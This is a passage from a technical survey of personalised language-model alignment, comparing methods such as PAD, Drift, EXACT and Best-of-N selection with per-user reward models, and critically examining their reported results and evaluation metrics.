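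The separation is exact only if the model continues the text the same way for everyone, but steering changes how it continues. Chen, Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss for a new preference is at most proportional to the length of the text and to the distance between the new w_p and the nearest one already learned. The guarantee is therefore useful for preferences close to those in training, but it weakens as answers get longer.

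PAD does not write out continuations to estimate ψ. It compares two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on preference data (π_θ) and the frozen original (π_ref). In theory, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities for a token gives the token's advantage, meaning how much it improves on the expected future reward at that position. The decoder takes the base model's ten most probable tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

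log p(a) + β · w_p · log(π_θ(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))

with β set to 1. Higher values of β raised the rewards up to a point, after which helpfulness and harmlessness declined.

Of the about 225,000 training examples, 160,000 cover helpfulness, harmlessness, humour and their combinations. Another 35,000 come from HelpSteer2, which has ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and 30,000 concern harmlessness alone. A short description, such as "expert and comprehensive", precedes each instruction. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss in two stages. The first stage trains the language model to produce general features while w_p stays fixed. The second freezes the model and trains an added layer that turns the description into w_p.

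That layer outputs a vector of 4,096 numbers, so a user can read and edit the description but not the vector. The data also don't identify individual users, so PAD learns one general idea of humour. Two people who ask for "humour" get the same reward even if they find different things funny.

### What PAD gains over a prompt

Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared PAD with nine other methods. One of them, preference prompting, only adds the preference to the base model's prompt. Another, MetaAligner, uses a second model to rewrite answers. The table shows how often GPT-4 rated each method's answers above the base model's, averaged over helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The methods targeted these aims either one at a time or all at once.

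| Method | P-SOUPS, one aim | P-SOUPS, three aims | HelpSteer2, one aim | HelpSteer2, three aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD | 84% | 78% | 80% | 69% |
| Preference prompting | 78% | 76% | 75% | 60% |
| MetaAligner | 77% | 71% | 73% | 72% |

The other seven methods, most of which retrain or merge models, scored between 33% and 81% on P-SOUPS and between 51% and 68% on HelpSteer2. PAD beat a plain instruction by six points or less in three of the four columns. When PAD was applied to all three aims at once on HelpSteer2, its answers won only 43% of the helpfulness comparisons.

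The gain is larger in reward-model scores, with the P-SOUPS average rising from 0.32 to 1.28, but humour accounts for more than four fifths of that increase. These scores are also less independent, because Chen, Zhang and colleagues labelled most of their training data by following a procedure from the same earlier project that produced the reward models.

PAD was then tested on three attributes missing from the training descriptions: expert, informative and creative. Each has an opposite (preliminary, concise and factual), which makes eight combinations. PAD improved the win rate for all eight and beat both preference prompting and MetaAligner. However, the training data already included ratings for complexity and verbosity, which are close to "expert" and "informative". The test therefore shows that PAD can handle new attribute names and combinations, but it is weaker evidence that PAD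 can handle new kinds of preference.

One published example also casts doubt on the judging. A user planning a trip to Okinawa wanted a "preliminary, concise, and factual" answer. Both PAD and preference prompting produced a five-item list, and PAD's began by thanking the user for considering its recommendation. GPT-4 preferred PAD's answer, partly for offering a "richer and more detailed visitor experience". The sample instructions for the judge include "level of detail" among the qualities to reward, which makes them a poor test of a preference for concise answers.

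PAD took 256 seconds on a test that the base model finished in 120 seconds, and it raised memory use from about 17 to 34 gigabytes. Using the same reward to choose among ten complete answers took 1,250 seconds. The reward model also worked with four other base models without retraining, and GPT-4 preferred the steered answers in 75% to 85% of comparisons.

### Drift: attribute scores from contrasting prompts

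PAD needs the user to describe what they want. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, instead infer the attribute weights from the user's choices, and they get the attribute scores from prompts, without training a reward model. A small language model reads an answer y to a question x under a neutral prompt s_0, "You are an AI assistant", and under an attribute prompt s_i, such as "You are an emotional AI assistant". The score for the attribute is

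r_i(x, y) = log π(y | x, s_i) − log π(y | x, s_0)

where π is the small model's probability for the answer. As with the preference reward in REAR, a positive score means that the attribute prompt makes the answer more probable. Kim and colleagues wrote 41 such prompts, covering style ("formal", "concise"), expertise ("engineer", "code") and outlook ("utilitarian", "pessimistic").

For each of the user's past comparisons, Drift subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's. Let d_i be the total of these differences for attribute i. The method looks for the weights that maximise w_1 · d_1 + w_2 · d_2 + …, with the squares of the weights summing to 1. Without that condition, larger weights would always do better. The solution is

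w_i = d_i / √(d_1² + d_2² + …)

If the botanist's choices give totals of 6 for expertise and 8 for brevity, the weights are 0.6 and 0.8. The weights require no iterative training, and a new choice only adds to the totals.

During decoding, Drift keeps the seven attributes with the largest weights, positive or negative, and computes

score(token) = log p(token) + (1/β) · Σ w_i · [log π(token | s_i) − log π(token | s_0)]

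with β = 0.5, which doubles the attribute scores. Using the scores in the earlier table, "Anthocyanins" gets −2.30 + 2 × (0.6 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.90 for the botanist, well above "Leaves" at −0.51. Drift then samples from the adjusted probabilities. The adjustment more than doubled the average uncertainty about the next token, from 0.27 to 0.63 bits, so Kim and colleagues recommend restricting the draw to the most probable tokens.

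With seven attributes, the small model runs eight times per token, once for each attribute and once for the neutral prompt. If the small model has 1 billion weights, this roughly doubles the computation for a base model with 8 billion weights and adds about 11% for one with 70 billion. As with GenARM, both models must divide text into the same tokens.

Drift falls between self-evaluation and a separate reward model. It scores attributes with a smaller model from the same family as the base model. The smaller model's ability to score an attribute such as formality comes from general training, as in self-evaluation and in Persona-judge, which also names attributes in its prompts. The attribute weights are fitted to one person's choices, as in a personal reward model. An operator could use the base model both to generate text and to score attributes. This would amount to self-evaluation with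 fitted weights, but would require eight extra passes through the larger model.

### How well Drift works with few examples

Kim and colleagues built a dataset called Perspective, in which GPT-4 plays ten personas and, as each one, rates answers to about 7,600 questions. Drift predicted the personas' choices better with 50 examples than an ordinary reward model did with 500, and its performance levelled off after about 100. Kim and colleagues also tested six real PRISM users who had each made more than 50 comparisons. With up to 40 examples per user, Drift did clearly better than ordinary reward models, which did little better than chance. The average PRISM user made only 19.5 comparisons, so these six supplied much more data than usual.

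To test generated text, Kim and colleagues gave each method 100 examples per persona and had GPT-4 compare the results with the base model's ordinary answers. On Llama-8B, Drift won 63% of comparisons, ARGS 50%, choosing the best of ten answers 54%, and retraining with DPO 52%. ARGS and the best-of-ten method both relied on a reward model fitted to those 100 examples, so the comparison mostly shows how poor that model was. The comparison did not include methods that share components across users, such as PReF. The preprint's abstract describes Drift as significantly better than standard preference training, while the published EMNLP version's abstract calls its performance "comparable".

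*EXACT*, which proposes a competing method, retested Drift and found smaller gains. It evaluated Drift on samples of ten users at a time and compared it with putting the user's past choices in the base model's prompt.

| Base model | PRISM: choices in prompt | PRISM: Drift | Summaries: choices in prompt | Summaries: Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.2% | 59.0% | 57.5% | 58.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.3% | 61.3% | 63.6% | 58.2% |
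| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.8% | 56.2% | 54.0% | 55.6% |

Each PRISM user had about 16 comparisons for fitting and four for testing, which gave roughly 120 test comparisons across all users. Differences of one or two points are well within the margin of error for a sample that small. The fitting data also fell far short of the 50 examples Drift is meant to have. The retest still suggests that Drift offers little to a user with a typical amount of data.

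### What a fixed list leaves out

Like a factorised reward, an attribute-based one misses any preference that its components don't cover. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of this by replacing their prompts with the five rated qualities in HelpSteer2, which have carefully built training data. Accuracy fell, even though the individual scores should have been more precise. Cutting their own list from 40 attributes to ten reduced accuracy only slightly, and even five well-chosen ones did better than the HelpSteer2 set. A long list seems to help mainly because it is more likely to include the few attributes that matter to a given user. The cuts reduced accuracy more for real users than for simulated ones, so describing real preferences may take more attributes.

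None of the 41 prompts mentions tables or links, though Fradkin and colleagues found that people differ in how much they like each. Adding an attribute to Drift takes only a new prompt, but someone has to notice that the attribute is missing.

Another option is to find attributes in the data and name them afterwards. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) extracts many features from a reward model's internal state and uses GPT-4o to describe them from the texts that activate them. One feature responds to calculation and programming, another to ethical themes such as privacy. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives written principles from preference data, and people can then check these principles for bias.

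Such labels can be accurate without giving a user much information about style. Wang, Mu and colleagues trained reward components on Reddit answers without topic labels. When training penalised overlap, 85% of the prompts that most strongly activated a component came from a single category (academic, professional, cooking or fiction), compared with 61% under ordinary training. But a high weight on the cooking component doesn't show whether the user likes long or short recipes.

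### Adding attributes together

A weighted sum assumes that each attribute affects the reward independently of the others. But a user may enjoy jokes in casual replies and dislike them in formal ones. The weight on humour would need to be positive for casual replies and negative for formal ones, so no single weight works. A separate attribute for "formal with jokes" would solve the problem, but 41 attributes make 820 possible pairs.

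Overlapping attributes cause a different problem in Drift, because it sets each weight without regard to the others. Suppose "direct" gives every answer the same score as "concise". The botanist's totals become 6, 8 and 8, and the weights become 0.47, 0.62 and 0.62. The combined weight on brevity is 2.7 times the weight on expertise, up from 1.3 times, although the botanist's choices have not changed.

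Neither PAD nor Drift tests additivity directly. *EXACT*, which writes the chosen attributes into a single prompt, offers indirect evidence. Its search adds one attribute at a time, and when choosing three it reached 90% to 97% of the best possible set's score. Strong interactions between attributes would probably have lowered that percentage. But the search measures each new attribute alongside those already chosen, so it can account for some interactions, which Drift's sum cannot do.

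### One profile for every task

Drift applies the same weights to every prompt. For each of the user's past comparisons, *EXACT* instead picks the three attributes that most increase the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For a new prompt, it finds the most similar past prompt and reuses its attributes. On the summary data, these attributes shifted the probabilities towards the answer the user preferred in 61% to 66% of test pairs, depending on the base model. A single set of attributes for all prompts did so in 54% to 57%.

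This is evidence against a fixed profile, though the test used a weak one. It was the set of attributes that scored highest on the training data, rather than an average over the user's whole history, like Drift's weights. *EXACT* also cites users whose best attributes differ between prompts, such as formal and concise for one prompt and concise and emotional for another. But there are 11,480 ways to choose three attributes from its list of 42, so sets fitted to single comparisons would often differ by chance, even for a user whose taste never changed.

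With PAD, the user can write a different description for each task. This avoids the problem, but the user has to do the work.

### Inspecting and correcting the weights

Drift's weights can be read as a profile of a user's preferences. One PRISM user wrote that they used language models only to learn languages. The user's choices favoured "concise" most strongly, with an average score difference of 1.46, and went against "old-fashioned" (−1.19), "exclamatory" (−1.10) and "proverb" (−1.09). Kim and colleagues point out that archaic phrasing and proverbs could hinder someone learning a language. This explanation is plausible, although they proposed it after seeing the numbers.

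A user who disagrees with such a profile could set a weight to zero or reverse its sign, and the next answer would reflect the change. An operator could also block certain attributes, such as "sycophant" and "conspiracy" on Drift's list. A user who tends to choose flattering answers might get a positive weight on "sycophant", while an unnamed vector could encode the same taste without anyone noticing.

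An attribute's name may not match what its score measures. In Drift, "concise" is defined by how a small model's writing changes when it is told to be concise, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts may not capture their attribute accurately. Overlapping attributes also make corrections harder, since a user who removes "concise" may still get short answers because of "direct".

It is also uncertain whether people would make good corrections. When GPT-4 predicted PRISM users' choices from their self-descriptions and stated preferences, it was right only about 57% of the time. Neither PAD nor Drift was tested with users editing their own profiles, so no one has measured whether users prefer the answers an edited profile produces.

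## Choosing among complete answers with a personal reward model

In Best-of-N sampling, the base model generates N answers to the same prompt, the user's reward model scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. The reward model scores only finished answers, so the method works even with a commercial service that returns nothing else.

### Why finished answers are easier to score

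Best-of-N applies a reward model only to finished answers, the kind of text it was trained on, whereas guidance at every token also requires it to score fragments, which it was not trained on. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, show how severe this problem can be with a reward model that gives 0 to every fragment and the right reward to every finished answer. Such a model would provide no guidance until the last token, but it would still pick the best of N finished answers. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes training a reward model to score a fragment by the best answer it could lead to, a prediction that best-of-N does not need.

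Only the order of the scores matters, so an operator doesn't have to set a baseline or a weight λ for each user. But selection cannot produce an answer the base model didn't write. If 5% of the base model's answers would suit the formal user, ten samples will include at least one 40% of the time, thirty samples 79% and sixty-four samples 96%. If only one answer in 10,000 would suit that user, sixty-four samples will include one 0.6% of the time, however good the reward model is. The main experiments therefore put some of the user's past writing, or a summary of the user, in the base model's prompt, which should make suitable answers more common.

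### What a perfect selector could gain

Oracle selection picks the best of the N answers using the evaluation metric itself. It gives an upper limit for any reward model choosing among the same answers, but it can't be used in practice because it needs the reference text in advance. The metric is usually ROUGE, which measures word overlap between an answer and a reference, ideally the text the user actually wrote. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-L measures the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

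Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, sampled 64 answers per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on nine datasets. Three contain short texts (headlines, paper titles and tweets), three contain long answers to questions, and three contain explanations of why a product or place suits a user. On all nine, the oracle's score kept rising as the pool grew to 64 answers, so the pools contained much closer matches than a typical single answer. Reward models fitted to general preferences rarely selected them. The best of four such models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, obtained at most 23% of the possible gain on one dataset and less than 12% on the other eight. On the question-answering data it did no better than taking a single answer.

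Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, prove that the oracle's average score is at most

μ + σ · c · √(ln N)

where μ is the average quality of the base model's answers for a user, σ is how much their quality varies, and c is a constant. The proof assumes that extreme scores are about as rare as in a normal distribution. The formula sets a ceiling and doesn't guarantee that the oracle will reach it, but the measured curves followed this shape closely once Zhang and He had fitted the constant.

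The gain grows slowly because each new answer is less likely to beat the best one so far. Under this formula, ten answers give 82% of the gain from thirty, and doubling the gain from ten would take 10,000 answers. Even so, the oracle needed only five to ten answers to outperform a base model fine-tuned on each user's own writing. Fine-tuning and selection can also work together, but there is less to gain when the base model's answers are already good and similar to one another.

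### Shared and per-user reward models on five writing tasks

Zhang and He then tested how much of this gain a learned reward model could achieve. The tasks were writing news headlines (LaMP-4), research paper titles (LaMP-5), abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. Each prompt came with three to five examples of the user's past writing, and the base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, generated up to 30 answers.

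Zhang and He labelled each answer with the average of its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores against the user's real text, and trained reward models with 1.5 billion weights to predict that label instead of training them on choices between answers. They trained one shared model on everyone's data and a separate model for each user on that person's data alone. The users were the 20 or 30 with the longest histories in each task, so the per-user models had far more data than most people could supply.

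The shared and per-user reward models both performed much worse than the oracle. On paper titles, the shared model did no better than picking an answer at random. On product reviews, the per-user models did worse than the shared one. Zhang and He attribute these results to two failures.

They call it query-level reward hacking when the reward model's scores for the answers to a prompt correlate negatively with true quality, so that selection tends to favour the worse answers. On paper titles, this happened for 46% of prompts under the shared model and 37% under the per-user models. Random scores would produce a negative correlation about half the time, so the shared model seems more likely to have almost no signal than to have a flaw that particular answers exploit.

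In user-level collapse, the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything written for a user. Zhang and He count a user as collapsed if the correlation between score and quality is below 0.1. On product reviews, this happened to five of the 20 users (25%) under the per-user models and to none under the shared one. Collapse was more common among users whose candidate answers all had similar ROUGE scores, which gave the model little to learn from.

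### A formula for the gain from selection

Zhang and He combine these failures in a formula for the average improvement over a randomly chosen answer:

gain = (1 − a) · [(1 − b) · ρ₊ − b · |ρ₋|] · σ · c · √(ln N)

- a is the share of users whose reward model has collapsed.
- b is the share of prompts, among the remaining users, on which the scores correlate negatively with quality.
- ρ₊ is the average correlation on the other prompts, and ρ₋ is the average on the negative ones.
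- σ, c and N have the same meaning as before.

The derivation starts from the oracle's gain, σ · c · √(ln N). If a reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, an answer that scores two standard deviations above average has an expected quality 2ρ standard deviations above average. Picking the highest-scoring answer therefore obtains a fraction ρ of the oracle's gain. This assumes that the relationship between score and quality is linear, and that it holds as well for the best answers as for ordinary ones.

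For collapsed users, ρ is close to zero and selection gains nothing, so the formula has a factor of 1 − a. For other users, selection gains in proportion to ρ₊ on a share 1 − b of prompts and loses in proportion to |ρ₋| on the remaining share b. The expression before σ is the fraction of the oracle's gain achieved with the reward model, and it does not depend on N.

The measurements for product reviews show how the parts combine.

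| Reward model | a | b | ρ₊ | ρ₋ | Fraction of the oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0 | 0.04 | 0.486 | −0.122 | 0.46 |
| Per-user | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.324 | −0.254 | 0.16 |

For the per-user models, the bracketed term is 0.81 × 0.324 − 0.19 × 0.254 = 0.214, and multiplying by 0.75 gives 0.16. Without collapse, the fraction would have been 0.21, still less than half of the shared model's 0.46. Collapse therefore explains less than a fifth of the difference, although Zhang and He present it as the reason the per-user models lost. The per-user models' weaker ranking of the answers to each prompt mattered more.

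That weakness is easy to miss because the per-user models had the higher average correlation when measured by user, 0.43 against 0.40. This is probably because a model can raise its correlation across all of a user's prompts by recognising which prompts are easy. That ability doesn't help with best-of-N, which compares only answers to the same prompt.

Zhang and He describe a trade-off between shared models, which are stable but impersonal, and per-user models, which are more accurate but unstable. Their averages support this only weakly. Across the five tasks, collapse affected 11% of users under the shared model and 15% under the per-user models, but negative correlations were more common under the shared model (31% of prompts, compared with 25%). By the formula, per-user models did better on headlines, titles and abstracts, while the shared model did better on Reddit posts and product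 reviews.

The formula's predictions differed from the observed ROUGE scores by 2.9% on average. This small average error makes the formula look more precise than it is, because selection changes ROUGE only slightly. In one version of the abstract task, random selection scored 0.243 and the oracle 0.271, so an error of 3% would be more than a quarter of the possible gain. Zhang and He also fitted σ · c to each task's oracle curve and measured the other quantities on the same held-out data they used for evaluation. The formula is therefore a good way to diagnose a reward model, but they did not test how well it predicts scores for new users.

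It also shows that a larger N lowers quality when the bracket is negative. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical review that shares its main title with the textbook, likewise warns that in Best-of-N generally, more samples make it easier to find an answer that exploits an error in the reward model.

### Learning a variance along with the reward

Zhang and He's remedy is a per-user reward model that predicts two numbers for each answer, a mean m and a variance v. The variance represents how far off the prediction is likely to be. For an answer whose true score is y, the training loss is

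½ · ln(v) + (y − m)² / (2v)

Suppose an answer's true score is 0.5 and the model predicts 0.2. With a variance of 0.01, which indicates confidence, the loss is 2.20. With a variance of 0.09, it is −0.70. The model can therefore reduce its loss by giving a high variance to answers it cannot predict. The first term stops it from giving every answer a high variance, since that would raise the loss on answers it predicts well.

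The variance controls how strongly each example changes the mean. The pull on m is (y − m)/v, which is 30 in the confident case and 3.3 in the uncertain one. A learned variance reduces the influence of unpredictable examples. Under ordinary squared-error training, these examples keep their full influence, and the model may end up predicting nearly the same score for everything or memorising accidental patterns. After training, selection uses only the mean. Zhang and He also tried favouring or avoiding uncertain answers, but neither beat using the mean alone.

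Collapse disappeared on all five tasks, and the share of prompts with negative correlations fell from 25% to 6%. The table gives ROUGE scores with 30 answers when the base model's prompt described the user's style.

| Task | Random | Shared | Per-user | Per-user with variance | Oracle | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.137 | 0.170 | 0.218 | 55% |
| Paper titles | 0.381 | 0.376 | 0.398 | 0.430 | 0.477 | 51% |
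| Abstracts | 0.243 | 0.245 | 0.248 | 0.261 | 0.271 | 63% |
| Reddit posts | 0.189 | 0.193 | 0.194 | 0.213 | 0.226 | 65% |
| Product reviews | 0.165 | 0.164 | 0.175 | 0.194 | 0.203 | 76% |

Adding examples of the user's writing to that description raised the range to between 60% and 84%. Zhang and He summarise their results as closing 51% to 84% of the gap to the oracle, which matches the results from these two prompts. With examples alone, their main set-up, the figure was 49% for headlines. For paper titles, the formula gives 31% and fits the observed scores closely.

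The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. In a stability check on headlines, with answers drawn from a pool of 40, random selection scored 0.186, the new reward model 0.288 and the oracle 0.601, so the model closed only 25% of the gap between random selection and the oracle. Going from 30 answers to 40 can hardly explain why the oracle's score rose from 0.230 to 0.601, although Zhang and He attribute the different scores to the size of the pool.

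The learned variance also accounts for only part of the improvement. On headlines, per-user models scored 0.139 when trained with squared error and 0.156 with the new loss. Adding a training term that pushes apart the scores of two good answers when one is better raised the score to 0.179. This term had no effect with squared error, so it seems to help only in combination with the new loss.

### Selectors that need no training

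Training a reward model for each user is a burden, so several researchers have tried to choose among answers without one. Zhang and He ran a knockout tournament between candidate headlines. The 4-billion-parameter base model, with a description of the user in its prompt, compared two headlines at a time. It picked the one with the higher ROUGE score 49.9% of the time, which is no better than chance.

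A strong general-purpose model did little better when it was given the user's history and scored each answer separately. It ranked the user's real headline 12.7 out of 30 on average, where chance would give 15.5. But it placed the real headline in its top five 35% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance, so Zhang and He's conclusion that general models cannot recognise a user's style from limited history is slightly too strong.

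*PrefReward* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures a text's style with a language model, using the 41 attributes from Drift. At each position in the text, it records the probability the model assigns to each attribute word, such as "formal" or "vivid", as the next token. Averaging these probabilities over the text gives a style profile. The method generates ten product reviews and returns the one whose profile is closest to the average profile of the user's past reviews.

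With Llama2-7B, ROUGE-1 was 0.316, compared with 0.314 for an answer generated without personal information. With a smaller model already trained on the task, ROUGE-1 was 0.339, compared with 0.328 for putting past reviews in the prompt. Wu and colleagues do not report the score for choosing randomly among the ten reviews, so it is unclear how much of these small gains came from the style profile.

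### Reading the base model's hidden states

A reward model normally processes every answer from the beginning, although the base model has already processed the same text while generating it. Ma and colleagues instead reuse the base model's hidden states. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that a language model computes for each token and uses to predict the next one. Their ranker takes the hidden states at the end of the question, the user's profile and the answer, each containing 3,584 numbers. A small network turns the combined list into one score.

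The standard version of this network has 2.8 million weights, and the versions tested ranged from 1 million to 30 million. All users share the same network, and the score depends on the user only through the profile, a few past texts or a short summary, so the network doesn't need to be fitted to each new user.

To train the ranker, Ma and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt, labelled each answer with its ROUGE-L score, and rescaled the labels so that every prompt had the same average and spread. The ranker therefore had to learn which answers to a given prompt are better, because learning which prompts are easy would not lower its loss.

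With 64 answers to choose from, the ranker beat all four shared reward models on all nine datasets. Its lead over the best of them ranged from 0.010 ROUGE-L on tweets to 0.048 on Amazon explanations. This comparison favoured the ranker, because it was trained to predict ROUGE and the shared models were trained on people's general preferences. For a fairer comparison, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned one of the shared models, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, separately for each dataset on the same kind of labels as the ranker.

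The fine-tuned model beat the ranker on every dataset, by 0.004 to 0.026. It obtained 22% to 70% of the oracle's gain, compared with 12% to 66% for the largest ranker. Much of the advantage over the shared models thus came from training on the right target. Using the hidden states preserved most of that advantage with a network less than 0.4% of the size. Making the ranker larger hardly helped, as scores differed by at most 0.006 across the four sizes.

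The ranker's choices may not be very personal. On the three recommendation datasets, Ma and colleagues compared it with methods fitted to each user's own data, including VPL, PReF and LoRe. VPL scored about the same as the ranker, and PReF and LoRe scored slightly lower. When the researchers gave each user another user's data or fitted weights, the average score of the selected answers changed by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, including the ranker.

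Ma and colleagues explain that the base model had already seen the user's profile when it wrote the answers, so every candidate was personalised to some degree. The selectors only had to judge which candidate came closest to the reference, and they apparently did so in much the same way for every user. The gain from selection on these datasets is therefore not evidence that a personal reward beats a shared one trained for the same task.

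### Steering a single answer

The same ranker can guide the base model during writing, which avoids generating 64 answers. Ma and colleagues use it only when the base model's next-token prediction is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. An entropy of 1 corresponds to about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 2 to about 7.4.

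If the entropy is 1 or less, the base model writes its most probable token. If it is higher, the method calculates which small change to the current hidden state would most increase the ranker's score. The base model's output layer converts that change into an adjustment u for every token in the vocabulary, and the method then picks the token with the highest value of

raw score + α · u

The strength α rises from 0 at an entropy of 1 to 5 at an entropy of 8. At an entropy of 2, α is 0.71. Suppose the leading tokens are "Hi", with a raw score of 2.0, and "Dear", with 1.8, and that their adjustments are 0.1 and 0.5. The totals are 2.07 and 2.16, so the answer opens with "Dear". (In practice the method leaves the first three tokens alone, because there is too little text to judge.)

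This guidance did as well as choosing the best of two to four answers on short texts and long answers to questions, and the best of one or two on recommendations. Results varied by dataset. On tweets, guidance scored 0.426, beating the best of 64 answers (0.412), but on headlines it scored 0.136, worse than a single sampled answer (0.144).

Guidance will probably achieve only part of the gain. It generates one answer and cannot go back if an early token leads to an unsuitable one, whereas selection compares 64 complete answers. The ranker was also trained on the final states of complete answers, so using it mid-sentence brings back the problem with fragments. It also acts only when entropy exceeds the threshold, which happened at 4% to 39% of tokens, depending on the dataset.

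The ranker may account for little of even this partial gain. Guidance always takes the top-scoring token, while the answers it was compared with were random samples, and taking the most probable token can raise ROUGE by itself. Ma and colleagues do not report results without the ranker, but they did raise the entropy threshold from 1 to 4, at which the ranker would almost never intervene. Scores rose on four datasets and fell on five, by no more than 0.005.

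### Word overlap as a stand-in for preference

In these experiments, a "better" answer is one that shares more words with a reference text. This measure can favour the wrong answer. If a user's headline was "Harry leaves the cockpit", then "Harry leaves the army" shares three of its four words and scores 0.75 on ROUGE-1, while "Prince Harry stops flying" scores 0.25, although only the second has the right meaning. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) also objects that overlap measures assume a single correct reference, when a user might be equally happy with several answers.

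ROUGE detects personal style, but only weakly. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of model-written texts, one written with a sample of an author's work in the prompt and one without. It tested which text each measure rated as closer to a genuine text by that author. ROUGE-L favoured the personalised text in 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best language-model judge favoured it in 68%, but the difference from ROUGE-L could be due to chance. Combining several measures worked better than relying on one.

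In the selection experiments, the reference usually answers the same prompt as the candidates, so candidates also score higher on ROUGE for correctly guessing what the user had to say. A product review, for example, scores higher if it mentions the fault this user found. The oracle can pick out such guesses, but a reward model cannot if the user hasn't mentioned the fault before. Part of the gap to the oracle therefore probably cannot be closed, and narrowing it would not always mean a better match to the user's taste.

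Results on other metrics make it unlikely that the reward models only learned quirks of ROUGE. Ma and colleagues' ranker also beat the shared models on BLEU, another measure of word overlap, which it was not trained on. When Zhang and He scored headlines by meaning instead of word overlap, their model with a learned variance closed about half the gap between random selection and the ROUGE oracle. Both metrics still measure similarity to a reference, however.

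Similarity to a person's own writing is also an imperfect measure of that person's approval. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited model-written drafts for tasks such as wedding vows and apology letters. By an automatic measure of style, the edited texts were still closer to model-written text than to the participants' unaided writing. Yet the participants considered the edited texts as representative of their style as their unaided writing. A selector that maximises similarity may therefore be choosing answers based on differences that users do not notice or do not mind.

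### What it costs to write N answers

When the reward model is small, generating the answers takes almost all the computing time in Best-of-N. In Zhang and He's measurements, the base model took 1.5 seconds to generate a headline and the reward model took 2.3 milliseconds to score it. Generating thirty headlines one after another would take 45 seconds, and scoring them all would take 0.07 seconds. Generating them in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation.

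With a large reward model, scoring matters too. Ma and colleagues measured the time for 64 answers on a single graphics processor.

| Step | Time for 64 answers |
|---|---|
| Writing short answers | 0.65 seconds |
| Writing long answers | about 11 seconds |
| Scoring with a reward model of 7 to 8 billion weights | 2.4 seconds |
| Scoring with the ranker | 0.0001 seconds |
| Extra pass to obtain hidden states | 0.13 seconds |

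For short answers, scoring with a large reward model takes more than three times as long as generating the answers, partly because generation runs on faster software. An operator could avoid the extra pass by saving the hidden states during generation, though Ma and colleagues had not built this. The ranker also needs access to those states, so it loses Best-of-N's advantage of working with any commercial service.

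An operator can reduce the number of answers by stopping early. Let u be the share of the base model's possible answers that the best one so far would beat. With a perfect selector, N more answers raise that share on average by

N / (N + 1) − u + u^(N+1) / (N + 1)

If the best answer so far beats 70% of the answers the model could write, generating ten more will raise that figure by about 21 percentage points on average. If it already beats 95%, ten more will add only about one point. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) uses this calculation to decide, after scoring a first batch of answers, whether to generate a second. It also takes into account how long the first batch took, because a busy server will probably be slow again.

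In simulations with shared reward models, the method matched the quality of choosing from 40 answers while generating about 10% fewer. It would have saved 25% if u were known exactly, but an operator has to estimate u from the first batch's scores. When waiting time also mattered, the saving ranged from almost nothing when large batches took no longer than small ones to 28% when time grew in proportion to batch size.

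Extra answers are harder to justify when the personal reward model is weak. The per-user models for product reviews achieved only 16% of the oracle's gain, so the 21-point gain from ten more answers would shrink to roughly three points, while generating those answers would take the same amount of compute.

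## Whether accurate personal reward models produce better text

Researchers usually judge a personal reward model by how well it predicts which of two finished answers a user prefers. Operators, however, want to use it to steer a base model toward writing text the user prefers. Rezk and colleagues tested whether better prediction leads to better text, and in most of their experiments it did not.

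### Four measurements

| Measurement | What researchers count | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy | how often the reward model scores the user's chosen answer above the rejected one | rewards for unfinished text, and the size of the reward gap |
| Policy accuracy | the same, but with the score that guides decoding, which combines the reward and the base model's probabilities | whether the decoder would write anything like either answer |
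| Win rate judged by a reward model | how often a reward model scores guided text above ordinary text | errors in the reward model itself |
| Similarity to the user's text | how closely the output matches what the user wrote for the same prompt | good answers that the user did not happen to write |

Rezk and colleagues introduced policy accuracy. For an answer y, they add up the ARGS score over all its tokens:

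s(y) = Σ [log p(token) + λ · r_u(text up to and including that token)]

Suppose the formal user chose a formal two-token reply over a casual one, and λ is 1. The numbers are invented.

| Reply | Sum of log p | Reward after first token | Reward for whole reply | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal (chosen) | −1.7 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Casual (rejected) | −0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.5 |

The reward model correctly scores the finished casual reply 0 and the other reply 1.0, but the combined score favours the casual one. This is because the base model assigns the casual reply a higher probability and the reward model scores the opening incorrectly.

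Reward accuracy also ignores how much higher the reward model scores the preferred text, although a small difference may not be enough to overcome the base model's probabilities. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found a similar problem in reinforcement learning. The variance of a reward model's scores correlated strongly with how much training improved the language model, while accuracy alone was a less reliable guide.

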